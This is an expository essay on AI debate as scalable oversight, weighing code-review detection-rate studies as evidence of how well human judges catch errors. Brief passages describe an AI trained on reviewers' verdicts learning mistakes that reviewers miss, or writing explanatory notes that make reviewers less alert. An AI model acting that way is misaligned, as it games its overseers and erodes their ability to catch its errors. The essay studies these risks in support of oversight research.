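# How accurately people check work, and what that means for AI oversight by debate

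## The argument from review studies to debate

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one, picks the winner. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on how to give accurate feedback to systems more capable than their supervisors. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output of an autonomous AI agent directly, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate protocols.

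In debate, the judge decides who won an argument instead of reading everything, so its reliability depends heavily on how often the judge is wrong. Experiments with people judging debates are fairly few and recent. But software engineers have measured for decades how many errors people catch when they check each other's programs, both in code review, where a colleague reads a change to a program before it goes into use, and in inspection, an older and more formal procedure. Drawing a conclusion about debate from those measurements takes an argument with several steps, some weaker than others.

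### A program with one bad line

Suppose an AI, Alice, writes a 17-line program and claims that it is correct. The program does a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. A second AI, Bob, who earns a reward for convincing the judge that Alice is wrong, points to line 6.

Line 6, `int mid = (low + high) / 2;`, finds the middle of the remaining stretch by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. The program stores positions in a type of variable that cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647, so this line can fail on very long lists, even though it looks fine. Bob gives the example of a list of two billion entries with the wanted number in the upper half. On its second pass, the program adds 1,000,000,000 to 1,999,999,999. The sum is too big for the variable and wraps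 round to a negative number, so the program tries to read an entry at a negative position and crashes. The judge can settle the matter by doing one addition and comparing the result with the limit, without reading the other 16 lines or even understanding binary search.

The bug is real. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained that it was in the version he wrote for Java's standard library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The same bug went unnoticed for about two decades in a textbook version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested.

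Alice might reply that nobody will ever search a list that long. The dispute then moves to whether the original claim covered such lists, which is another small point the judge can look up. Bob may also be wrong. Line 5 keeps the search going as long as `low <= high`, and Bob could insist that it should use `<` instead. Alice would reply with a list of one entry, where `low` and `high` are both 0. With `<`, the search would stop before it began and report the entry as missing. The judge can work through that case in a few seconds and rule for Alice. A local check is a judgement like this one, made on one small step without a view of the whole.

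### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, set out the idea as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train by playing against copies of themselves, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. The proposal rests on the paper's central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that wants to win should tell the truth, even about matters far beyond the judge's own ability.

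The full argument for an answer may be a tree of points and counterpoints too large to check, and a debate follows only one path down it. But each side picks the branch that most damages the other's case, so if both are strong debaters, the path they take is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is the better player by watching one game between them.

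Irving and colleagues gave the example of counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a huge range and how many lie in each half. If the total is false, the figure for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until a single number is left, which takes about 30 splits for a range of a billion numbers. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and before then only has to add and subtract. If the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem in the complexity class PSPACE. By checking the answer of a single AI, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once someone supplies them.

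Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later made the saving more precise in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which asked how many bits of a debate the judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location Bob gives, Alice's value at that location, and the two values that went into it. For a computation of *s* elementary steps, this comes to at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. This is the binary search example on a larger scale, but a big difference is that their judge never makes a mistake.

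The narrowing works only if debaters have to stand by what they have said. In another example from the 2018 paper, Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and names one lemma as the *first* flaw. When Bob defends the lemma, Alice cannot retreat to an earlier line, having already conceded that everything before the lemma is sound. But the step that decides the dispute may be full of words the judge has never seen. A long debate could also be hard to follow even when each statement in it is easy to check. Irving and colleagues treated whether people are good enough judges as an empirical question and left it open. In the plain-language announcement, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two of them conceded that humans "might simply be poor judges".

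To test whether the opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single expert, human or AI, argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge can ask questions, but the consultant has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people score a model's outputs. If they cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces a model that merely sounds truthful.

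Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added a simpler comparison in which the judge answers the question with no help. They suspected that consultancy is rather easy to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time by design, so beating consultancy alone would be weak evidence for debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept debate and consultancy in much the same form. They also asked each judge for an answer before the debate began, to separate what the judge already believed from what the debate changed.

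### Misses, false alarms and accuracy

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. In the binary search debate, the judge might side with Alice even though line 6 is broken. This would be a miss, meaning that an error passes the check. Siding with Bob about line 5, which is fine, would be a false alarm. The detection rate is the share of actual errors that a checker finds. Here are invented figures for someone who checks 1,000 programs, 100 of which contain an error.

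| | Checker reports an error | Checker passes the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error present** | 60 (caught) | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| **No error** | 60 (false alarms) | 840 (rightly passed) | 900 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The checker is right about 900 programs out of 1,000 and is therefore 90% accurate, but the detection rate is only 60%, and half of the 120 reports are false alarms. A second checker who passed every program without opening it would also be 90% accurate, with a detection rate of zero.

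Accuracy also depends on how many programs are faulty, even if the checker's habits stay the same. The first checker catches 60% of errors and wrongly reports one sound program in 15. If half of the programs are faulty, accuracy falls to 77%. If only 1% are faulty, it rises to 93%, although 66 of the 72 reports per 1,000 programs are false alarms. This matters for debate because experimenters usually offer the judge two answers, one of them right, so a coin toss scores 50%. In real work, errors may be present in far fewer than half of cases, or in far more for hard tasks. Comparing an accuracy figure from a debate experiment with a detection rate from code review requires converting one into the other, which depends on knowing the share of cases that contained an error.

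*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) already divides debate judges' errors into these two kinds, but its names for them can be confusing. When a judge endorses a wrong answer, the paper calls this a "false positive" because the judge has said yes to the answer, whereas someone looking for errors would call it a miss.

Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. If a judge always believes Bob, the judge catches every faulty program but also rejects every correct one. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person can tell two cases apart from how readily the person reports an error. *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling debate judges in the same way. In training, both kinds of mistake do harm beyond the single case, because a miss rewards Alice for writing a faulty program and a false alarm rewards Bob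 for inventing a fault.

Studies of code review often use two further measures. The review rate is how fast someone reads, usually in lines of code (LOC) per hour. Defect density is the number of defects found per thousand lines, and people easily mistake it for a detection rate. A reviewer who finds 6 defects in 400 lines has found 15 per thousand, whether the code held 8 defects (a detection rate of 75%) or 30 (a rate of 20%). A high density may reflect a careful reader or bad code.

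It also matters whether a mistake would happen again. A judge who knows about the limit on line 6 but slips in the addition has made a random error. Another attempt or another judge will probably get it right, so repeating the check averages such errors out. A judge who doesn't know that these variables have a limit will approve line 6 every time, and so will every other judge who doesn't know it. This is a systematic error, and adding more such judges won't correct it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning among the sources of systematic error, and gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run.

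The error fraction (ε) is the share of questions on which the judge is wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same institute, stresses that ε is meaningful only relative to a stated distribution of questions. A judge who is wrong on 1% of the questions people normally meet could be wrong on a much larger share of the questions that trained debaters bring up.

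### Four premises

The case for expecting debate to work with human judges, so far as it draws on studies of review, runs as follows.

1. People who check work miss a substantial share of the errors in it, and researchers can measure that share.
2. They miss fewer when the piece is small, the reading slow and the session short.
3. Debate hands the judge such a piece.
4. The protocol still gives the right result at the error rate that remains.

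Premise 1 is a reason to want debate, because if reviewers caught nearly everything, a company could hire enough of them to read what its AI systems produce and wouldn't need two AI systems to argue about it. But Premise 1 also casts doubt on debate, because the judge is a human reviewer too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists good human input among the key assumptions of its safety argument.

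How serious the threat is depends on why people miss errors. If they miss them because there is too much to check, debate removes the cause, and premise 1 is mostly good news. But if they miss them because of a false belief, the judge will still hold that belief when checking a single line. The binary search bug is an uncomfortable example of this. According to Bloch, Bentley described the faulty line as taking the average of two numbers, which is wrong only for very large numbers. He hadn't overlooked the line among thousands of others, and looking at a small piece of code was not enough to reveal the error. In a debate, Bob adds a specific case in which the line fails, and this seems likely to help the judge more than the small size of the piece does.

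There is a second reason to worry about premise 1. Programmers' bugs are accidents, but training an AI on human reviewers' verdicts selects for mistakes that get past reviewers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the mistakes left after such training are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Miss rates measured on ordinary bugs may therefore understate how often a debate judge would miss an AI's mistakes. Debate addresses this by training Bob with rewards for finding those mistakes, but Bob still has to convince the judge that they are mistakes.

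Premise 2 is a claim about reviewers that measurements can test directly. Premise 3 is mainly about the design of the protocol, and it can fail in a couple of ways. Some questions depend on weighing many pieces of weak evidence together, and Irving and colleagues were unsure that a debate about any one piece would give the right answer. Bob may also be unable to find the flaw in a long argument, and then the judge never receives the small piece.

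Premise 4 is a matter of arithmetic once the error rate is known, but the result depends heavily on how the protocol uses the judge. If a verdict depends on one local check, a judge who gets 5% of such checks wrong gets 5% of debates wrong. If it depends on ten checks, and errors are independent and any one is enough to make the verdict wrong, the same judge gets about 40% of debates wrong.

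## How many defects code reviewers find

Nobody knows how many defects a real program contains, so researchers calculate detection rates by dividing the number of defects found by a substitute for the true total. Two studies that both report a 60% detection rate may have used quite different substitutes.

### What stands in for the true number

Experimenters often plant defects in a piece of code and count how many of them reviewers report. This gives an exact total to measure against, but the detection rate then depends on whether the experimenter chose obvious defects or subtle ones. The code also has to be short, because volunteers tend to give up on long reviews.

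The usual way to measure reviewers' detection rate on a working project is to count the defects that turn up later in testing or use. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) collects many such figures. An early one comes from Michael Fagan, who introduced formal inspection at IBM in the 1970s. In a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspectors found 38 defects in the design and code, and testers found 8 more. No others had turned up after six months of use, so Fagan reported that inspection had found 82% of the 46 defects.

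This method leaves out defects that nobody has found yet, so it can overstate the share that reviewers catch but can't understate it. For example, a count made after six months would not have included the binary search bug in Java's library. If the Aetna program held ten more defects like that, the inspectors' true rate was 38 out of 56, or 68%.

A third approach, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate how many animals live in a wood, biologists trap some, mark them, let them go and trap again. If many of the animals in the second catch are marked, the population is probably small. In a code review, two people separately list the defects they find in the same code, and a defect on both lists counts as recaptured.

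Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, a colleague finds 15, and 10 defects appear on both lists. The colleague has found half of the first reviewer's 20. If the colleague finds half of everything, then 15 is half of the total, and the program holds 30 defects. In general, for lists of length *n*₁ and *n*₂ with *m* defects in common, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Together, the two reviewers found 25 different defects, which leaves an estimated 5 undiscovered. Individually, they found an estimated 67% and 50% of all the defects.

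The method's weak point is that it assumes a reviewer who finds half of a colleague's defects finds half of all defects. This holds if the reviewers work independently and all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a program has 20 obvious defects, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones, each with only a 10% chance. Each reviewer will find about 20 defects, nearly all of them obvious, and about 16 will be on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 24 defects, when there are actually 40. The pair will seem to have found almost everything but will have missed about 16 defects. The overlap gives no information about defects that no reviewer can see, so the method can't detect the systematic errors that matter most for a debate judge. The estimate can also be too high if the two reviewers look for different kinds of defect, because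 their lists will barely overlap.

Statisticians have devised versions that relax these assumptions. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) compared six of them in a simulation with 48 combinations of reviewer ability and defect difficulty, to find which works best for deciding whether to inspect a document again. The best version lets the two reviewers differ in ability but treats all defects as equally easy to find. It did better than never inspecting a document twice, which is a weak baseline but was what most organisations did at the time.

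### From inspection meetings to lightweight review

In 1976, Fagan described an inspection procedure with fixed roles. He thought four people made a good team: a moderator, the code's author and two inspectors. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes how such an inspection usually runs.

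1. An organiser schedules the work.
2. The inspectors read the code, usually alone and often with a checklist of yes-or-no questions.
3. The team meets under the moderator, merges the lists, throws out the false alarms and records the real defects.
4. The author corrects the defects.

Some teams add a follow-up in which someone checks that the author has dealt with every point on the list. The meeting removes false alarms before anyone compiles the statistics, which is probably one reason why reports on inspection contain much more about misses than about false alarms.

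Most review today is far less formal. In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) studied six large projects, including the Linux kernel and the Apache web server. In these projects, an author emails a proposed change to a mailing list and anyone interested replies. Changes were small, with a median of 11 to 35 altered lines depending on the project and the type of review. One or two people usually responded, and a discussion had two to five messages. The share of changes that got no reply ranged from 3% at Subversion to 66% at FreeBSD. Other projects and companies review changes with web tools, also without a compulsory meeting or checklist.

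Developers on these open-source projects don't record how many defects a review found, so Rigby and colleagues counted "issues", which include questions and reviewers' misunderstandings of the code. Detection rates from working projects therefore come mostly from formal inspection, and they may not hold for the lighter kind of review.

### Where 57% and 60% come from

Inspections find on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents, according to a literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite. The figure comes from Briand and colleagues, who needed a detection rate to estimate how much money inspections save. They took three values for code inspection from published reports.

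The lowest detection rate, 19%, came from a sales and inventory system at Hewlett-Packard, where Franz and Shih counted only defects that testing could also have found. The highest, 70%, came from Weller's report on a project at Bull, which calculated its rate after system testing. The "most likely" value, 57%, is the average of five sources, including Collofello and Woodfield's report of 64% for a 700,000-line real-time system.

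So 57% is an average of averages with different denominators. It is also the most likely value, not the mean, of the triangular distribution that Briand and colleagues used in their simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its lowest, most likely and highest values. For code, these were 19%, 57% and 70%, which gives a mean of about 49%. For design documents, they were 25%, 57% and 84%, which gives a mean of about 55%.

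Briand and colleagues also conceded that organisations with encouraging results are more likely to have kept records good enough to publish, and to publish them. This bias and the defects that nobody had yet found suggest that 57% is too high.

Fagan's 82% looks like a contradiction but needn't be one, because it covers design inspection and code inspection together. If each of two inspections catches 57% of the defects that reach it, the pair catch 1 − 0.43², which happens to be 82%. (The sum is generous, because a mistake that a programmer makes while coding gets only one of the two inspections.)

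The other number people quote comes from Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), which reports that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%. It is a short magazine column that doesn't list the studies behind the range, and the 60% repeats a figure from a similar 1987 column. The 60% is weaker confirmation of the 57% than it seems, because both numbers probably rest on many of the same industrial reports.

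Both numbers can change, because how well people check depends partly on what they are told to do. Boehm and Basili report that perspective-based reading finds 35% more defects than undirected review. In this method, each reviewer examines the document from one point of view, such as a tester's. Laitenberger and colleagues tested it on code with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, and teams using it found more defects than teams using ordinary checklists.

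### Experiments with known defects

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered defects, and at least one well-known experiment found a much lower detection rate than the industrial averages. In that experiment, by Glenford Myers and included in the survey by Briand and colleagues, 59 highly experienced professionals tested or inspected a single program. Inspection found 38% of the errors on average. One program is thin evidence, but a lower rate is what we would expect if the industrial figures undercount the total number of defects.

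The order of the files can change how often reviewers find the same defect. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change spread over five files of 44 to 63 lines each, without telling them that it contained two planted bugs. One bug gave a discount only to customers above membership level 2, although the documentation promised it from level 2 upwards. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. One bug was in the first file and the other in the last, and their positions were swapped in half of the experiment.

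The odds of finding the discount bug were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so the share of reviewers who found it fell by less than 64%. If 60% of reviewers would find the bug in the first file, for example, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 0.54, and about 35% would find it in the last. Position made no difference to whether reviewers found the missing `break`. Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that files shown earlier attracted more comments. This fits the experiment, though it measures comments rather than defects found.

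Security flaws are harder to find because the code may work normally until someone attacks it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. At least 105 of them had three or more years of professional experience. The code accepted input from users without checking it, and each participant saw one of two versions of this flaw. In one, an attacker could type database commands into a field and have the program run them, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which benefited the user. The code on the screen contained everything a reviewer needed to spot either flaw.

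After the review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what or where, and invited anyone who hadn't found it to look again. Many did, but 60 of the 146 participants still had not found it, so the detection rate was 59% even after the warning. Some of the 60 may not have looked again, because the second look was optional for people who believed they had already found the flaw. People who often reviewed code tended to do better, and the version of the vulnerability with the textbook attack was much easier to find.

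An experiment with a single flaw measures the share of people who find one defect, whereas an inspection report gives the share of defects that one team finds. The misses in a single-flaw experiment may be random errors, or systematic ones made by people who don't know about that kind of flaw. The results of Braz and colleagues suggest that the errors were at least partly systematic. Even after a warning that something was wrong with the code, many participants missed the flaw, especially when they had to think up the attack themselves. The code was short, so the amount of reading can't fully explain the misses. Earlier work by Edmundson and colleagues, which Braz and colleagues cite, also found manual review of web applications relatively ineffective against SQL injection.

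*Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, a 2023 study of the OpenStack and Qt projects, found that fewer than 1% of review comments concerned security defects. Reviewers identified 539 (88%) of the 614 security defects in the sample, and the developers themselves raised the rest. The sample includes only defects that came up in discussion, so the 88% doesn't account for defects that everyone missed.

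### What the comments are about

Many of the problems code reviewers report are not bugs. For *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (2009), Mäntylä and Lassenius observed nine reviews at a software company and collected the results of 23 reviews by students. They sorted the findings into functional defects, which may make the program fail, and "evolvability" defects, which make it harder to understand or change, such as a misleading name or a duplicated passage. About 75% of the defects were evolvability defects. Functional defects made up about 20% of the findings at the company and 13% among the students.

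The meaning of an average detection rate depends on whether the study counts misleading names or crashes as defects. A debate judge who has to say whether a program is correct needs to find functional defects. A reviewer who is excellent at noticing poor names might still approve the binary search with the faulty line 6.

Mäntylä and Lassenius also counted false alarms, points that the review team itself decided, during the meeting or afterwards, were not defects. Their percentages imply that roughly one finding in ten was a false alarm. They also describe an earlier study of 130 inspection sessions, in which Siy and Votta classed 22% of findings as false alarms, 60% as evolvability defects and only 18% as functional defects.

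The 22% figure does not measure how often reviewers reject sound code. In the invented example of 1,000 programs above, half of the checker's reports were false alarms, but the checker wrongly reported only one sound program in 15. Working out how often reviewers reject sound code would require counting the sound pieces they left alone, and for ordinary code it isn't clear what counts as one piece. Research on review therefore provides a fair amount of evidence about how often a judge might miss an error, but very little about how often a judge might believe in one that isn't there.

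### "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs"

A similar confusion led to a dispute over "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", a 2015 paper from Microsoft by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford. The paper reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, let alone one serious enough to block a change, and concluded that review often fails at its stated purpose. But the share of comments that point to defects doesn't measure what share of the defects reviewers find.

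The blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* (Entropic Thoughts) replies that if 15% of review comments identify defects, it doesn't follow that reviewers found 15% of the defects. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments on a program and 15 of them identify real bugs. They found 75% of the bugs if the program had 20, but only 10% if it had 150. The share of comments is the same in both cases, and depends mostly on how much reviewers comment on other things. The Microsoft figure is close to the 13% to 20% that Siy and Votta, and Mäntylä and Lassenius, found for functional defects, and nobody took those results as evidence that review doesn't work.

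The objection is right, but the post also makes claims that its evidence doesn't support. It suggests that if reviews had four comments each, more than half of them would include one about a defect. If 15% of comments are about defects, four comments would include 0.6 on average. But some reviews will have several defect comments and others none, so if the comments are independent, about 48% of reviews will have at least one. If defect comments cluster in bad changes, the share is lower still. The post also gives 60% as the true detection rate, citing a 2003 book that Boehm co-wrote. That figure is about as old as the averages above and doesn't measure what reviewers at Microsoft caught. Nobody in this exchange had a count of the defects that the Microsoft reviewers missed, so the detection rate there is unknown.

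The Microsoft paper contains something closer to a measure of unnecessary comments. When reviewers had never seen a part of the program before, the programmer whose work they were reviewing considered only 33% of their comments useful. By their third review of the same part, the share had risen to about 67%. A useless comment may still be true, so this is not a false alarm rate. But it suggests that a newcomer to the material, as a debate judge often will be, raises many points that aren't useful.

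### Reviewed code and later defects

Another way to judge review is to check whether well-reviewed code has fewer defects later. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) did this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* for four releases of three open-source systems, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component (a directory of files), they compared the number of defects developers fixed in the six months after release with the share of changes that had been reviewed. They used statistical models to control for other known causes of defects, such as the component's size and earlier defects.

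Higher coverage went with fewer later defects in all four models, but the effect was statistically significant in only two. In Qt 5.0.0, 1,201 of the 1,339 components had every change reviewed, and 222 of them (18%) still had later defects, compared with 32 of the other 138 (23%). The gap was much wider in the next release, Qt 5.1.0, where 11% of the fully reviewed components had later defects, compared with 35% of the others. The simple comparison was significant only in Qt 5.1.0, but in the fuller model coverage had a significant effect in Qt 5.0.0 and not in Qt 5.1.0.

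How much people took part in reviews also seemed to matter. McIntosh and colleagues estimated up to five additional defects in components where code authors had approved most of their own changes. Defects were more weakly linked to changes that nobody discussed and to changes approved faster than 200 lines an hour, a limit taken from Kemerer and Paulk's work on student programs. The method rounds any positive fraction up to a whole defect, so an estimate of one defect may mean a predicted count well below one.

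These results did not hold up well. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and with the choice of variables, and models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. A component's size, authorship and earlier defects were much more reliable predictors. An analysis of how the variables depend on one another found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files with a long history of defects. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures probably explain no more than traditional measures do.

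This data could be compatible with reviewers catching 30% of defects or 60%. Nine in ten components have full coverage, which leaves little unreviewed code for comparison, and teams may well look hardest at the code they trust least. The inspection figures and the experiments with known defects are therefore better evidence on premise 1, and they support it. The industrial figures probably overstate how many defects reviewers find, but even by those figures reviewers typically miss around 40%, and in the experiments they miss at least that share.

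| Study | Setting | Denominator | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, in Briand and colleagues | Design and code inspections of a program at Aetna | 46 defects known after six months of use | 82% |
| Weller, in Briand and colleagues | Code inspection at Bull | Defects known after system testing | About 70% |
| Franz and Shih, in Briand and colleagues | Code inspection at Hewlett-Packard | Defects that testing could also find | 19% |
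| Briand and colleagues | Published reports on code inspection | Mixed | 57% "most likely", range 19–70% |
| Boehm and Basili | Peer reviews of various kinds | Not stated | Median about 60%, range 31–93% |
| Myers, in Briand and colleagues | Experiment with experienced professionals | Known errors in one program | 38% |
| Braz and colleagues | Experiment with 146 participants and about 140 lines of code | One planted vulnerability per participant | 59% of participants, including those who found it after a warning |

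## How the size of a change and reading speed affect detection

A common rule in software teams is that a reviewer should read no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, and no faster than 500 lines an hour. If the rule is sound, it supports premise 2, because a debate judge reads far fewer than 200 lines and could read them slowly. The best-known source for these numbers, a study at Cisco, did not measure the share of errors that reviewers found.

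### The Cisco study

For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing system, before it went into the shared code. Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco was using, ran a study of the reviews and summarised it in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The study covers 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side in a web browser and clicked on a line to comment, while the software recorded the time and the number of lines. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the reviews involved no meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

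According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a critical reading of the full results, the software also kept a log of defects, but the analysts did not fully trust it. They picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions. A defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so the count presumably includes misleading names as well as bugs. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, and found none in 61% of the reviews.

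The number of defects reviewers found per line of code fell steeply once a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Speed seemed to matter too. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, but in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average. Smart Bear also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

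### Why density can fall when attention doesn't

Smart Bear measured how effective a review was by its defect density, the number of defects found divided by the number of lines reviewed. This works for comparing two people who read the same code, since whoever finds more defects has done better. It is risky for comparing reviews of different sizes, because a larger review has a lower density even if it finds the same number of defects.

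A reviewer who finds a steady 15 defects an hour, about the rate Smart Bear says to expect, would find 75 defects per thousand lines in an hour spent on 200 lines, but 15 per thousand in an hour spent on 1,000 lines. The density is 80% lower in the second case, even though the reviewer was just as attentive. The table shows how the detection rate changes if the code contains 100 defects per thousand lines, a figure invented for this example.

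| Lines | Time | Defects present | Defects found | Found per thousand lines | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 hour | 20 | 15 | 75 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75% |

The one-hour review of 1,000 lines is bad because it misses 85 defects. The problem is too little time rather than the size of the change, since the same reviewer does as well on 1,000 lines as on 200 when given five times as long. This assumes that the reviewer doesn't tire and that defects don't get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A manager can't tell from a falling density curve alone whether to split a large change or just allow more time for it.

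The speed limit has the same problem. For a reviewer who finds *r* defects an hour and reads *v* lines an hour, the density is

*D* = 1,000 × *r* / *v*.

With *r* = 15, the density equals the study's average of 32 when *v* is about 470 lines an hour. Slower reviewers will score above average and faster ones below it, even if speed has no effect on how many defects a person finds in an hour. The study's dividing line of 400 to 450 lines an hour is close to this speed. Conley reports that the study found a roughly constant number of defects per hour, with 94% of reviews below 20 an hour whatever their size. If people stopped noticing defects above a certain speed, they would find fewer per hour at those speeds.

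But a steady hourly rate can't be the whole explanation. The study also found no clear relation between reviewers' speed and the size of the change. If speed didn't depend on size, large changes got proportionally more time, and a steady hourly rate would give the same density at every size. Yet a SmartBear white paper says that density is "almost zero after 400" lines.

Something else must then have lowered the number of defects found per line in the large reviews. Reviewers may have tired, or large changes may have contained fewer defects per line. Very small changes also distort the curve, because one defect in 20 lines counts as 50 per thousand lines. Of these explanations, only tiredness would be a reason to give reviewers smaller pieces.

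An older result from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has a similar weakness. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from 1987 to 1990, 34 of them of code. It concludes that putting more pages into an inspection "decreases the number of defects found", but its graph shows defects per page, which can fall while the total number rises. The laboratory limited inspection meetings to two hours, so a team with more pages had to go through them faster.

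### Authors who explain their code

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author of the code had added explanatory notes before the review began. Reviewers of these changes never found more than 30 defects per thousand lines, and most often they found none.

Smart Bear considered two opposite explanations. Authors may have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes and fixed them before review. Or the notes may have made the reviewers less critical. If an author writes "Here's where I call foo()", a reviewer may check that the line does call `foo` without asking whether it should. Reviewers would find fewer defects per line in either case, so defect density can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

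Smart Bear read 300 reviews with notes to decide between the two explanations. It firmly concluded that the code was better, because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised points about other parts of the program. Ganssle, a consultant who reviewed Smart Bear's book about the study, also thought that explaining code helps authors find their own problems. Conley was more inclined to think that the notes had made reviewers less alert, and wanted to know how often they found defects in the lines that authors had explained. The study didn't report this. The number of defects found later in testing would have been even better evidence.

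A programmer who explains their code to a reviewer, with nobody arguing the other side, is in much the same position as the consultant in consultancy. The Cisco programmers had no particular reason to mislead anyone. But an AI system that learns from reviewers' approval might learn to write notes that make reviewers less alert, so Smart Bear's reassuring result may not apply to it.

### Slower reviews find a larger share

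Better evidence on reading speed comes from a training course called the Personal Software Process. Programmers on the course write a series of small programs and log their time and every defect they find. The log includes defects found later in compiling and testing, so researchers can calculate the share that reviews caught. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two datasets from the course, with 371 and 246 programs. Slower reviews caught a larger share of the defects, even after controlling for the developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

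*An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), a doctoral thesis on similar data, gives detection rates for both slow and faster reviews, so we can compare them to see what slow reading adds. The recommended maximum reading speed is 200 lines an hour for a programmer working alone and 250 for a team.

| Type of review | Faster than the limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|
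| Own code, written in C | 42% | 52% |
| Own code, written in C++ | 44% | 53% |
| Own design, for programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Own design, for programs in C++ | 50% | 57% (difference not significant) |
| Team inspections of code | 72% | 61% (difference not significant) |

For code, keeping to the limit raised the detection rate by about 10 percentage points, but reviewers who did so still missed nearly half of the defects. Paulk found no speed at which performance suddenly improved. In his regression models, each extra hour per thousand lines added 2 to 4 percentage points to the share of code defects found. Slowing down from 200 to 100 lines an hour means spending 10 hours per thousand lines instead of 5, so by this estimate it would add 10 to 20 points. But the models explained only about a tenth of the variation between reviews, so how well any one review went depended mostly on other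 factors.

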